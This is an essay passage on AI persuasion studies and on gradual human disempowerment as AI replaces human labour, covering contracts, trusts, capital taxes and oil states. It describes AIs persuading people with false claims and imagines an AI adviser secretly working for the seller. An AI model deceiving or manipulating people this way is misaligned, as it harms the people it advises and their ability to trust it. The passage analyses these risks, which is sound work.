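The best evidence on current AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute. The team had AIs and humans try to change people's views on British policy in typed conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AIs moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

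The researchers also tested persuasion with real money. They gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A law imposing the same limits on AI salespeople might help at present. It would probably do much less against a superintelligence, which could choose its words far better within those limits.

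When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But someone who had signed a contract in the meantime would still be bound by it after she changed her mind. A long cooling-off period would help, though an AI that could talk to her every week might keep her persuaded until the period ended.

Giving up a house is a much larger sacrifice than giving up 21 pence. The people in the study had also volunteered for it and had little reason to resist a good cause. But the systems that beat the experts were far weaker than a superintelligence would be.

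A trusted AI adviser is the obvious defence. If the teacher's adviser were as capable as the seller's, she wouldn't need to understand the contract herself. A reader of Millidge's essay thought that solving alignment would also remove most of humans' disadvantage as investors. He compared it to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that people can make AIs that are both as capable as their rivals' AIs and loyal, and an adviser secretly working for the seller would be worse than none.

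The law could also treat people more like children. Courts commonly let children out of contracts they have signed, and trustees manage large inheritances for them. A human whose property was in a trust couldn't be talked into signing it away, but she would give up the right to manage it and would have to rely on the trustee.

### Institutions that no longer need people

All these defences are rules that some institution has to keep enforcing. Trammell and Patel think this is feasible. They argue that sharing wealth should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise. Zvi agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort if people stayed in control and could enforce it. He adds that the payments are charity once the recipients have no leverage.

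Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. They think governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because neither can function without people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumer spending about 70%, so companies make what people want. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which has given them reasons to educate people and let them vote. If AIs did the work and the fighting, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose this reason to look after people. Elections would then have to protect people without that incentive behind them.

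This can happen without any AI planning a takeover. A company that keeps slow human managers loses business to a rival that replaces them with AI. The rival grows richer and lobbies for laws that favor it, which leaves the next government that tries to protect people with less power to do so.

Competition between countries could have a similar effect. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. One raises its tax on capital, so the investor puts all new money into the other. At 5% interest, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one, but at 100% it takes no more than a year. A country that taxed machines heavily to support its people could soon be much smaller and weaker than one that let its people go hungry. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax needs strong international cooperation, and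 they aren't confident it will happen.

They do suggest that people could keep some power without being useful, because the ability to cause destruction also gives people power. An unemployed worker might still be able to engineer a virus, for example. They would like this kind of power to be widely shared, but not so great that anyone could devastate the world. Kulveit objected in a comment under their essay that a virus kills humans but does little harm to a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep fewer people around. His objection seems right for mechanised states, but less so for governments that still consist mostly of humans.

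*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A slow loss of power leaves people time to react. Those who saw their wages disappearing could vote for inalienable rights or a share of AI profits while governments still needed them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses would reinforce one another, since people with less money also have less influence over politics and culture.

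Countries that live on oil offer a rough test of whether rights survive when a government can raise money without taxing many workers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still pays generous pensions. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil money arrived, and the dictator's family became very rich while most people stayed poor. This suggests that rights can outlast a government's need for taxpayers if they are well established beforehand. But Norway's ministers, judges and police are Norwegians whose own parents draw those pensions, and superintelligent rulers might not have that personal reason to keep paying them.
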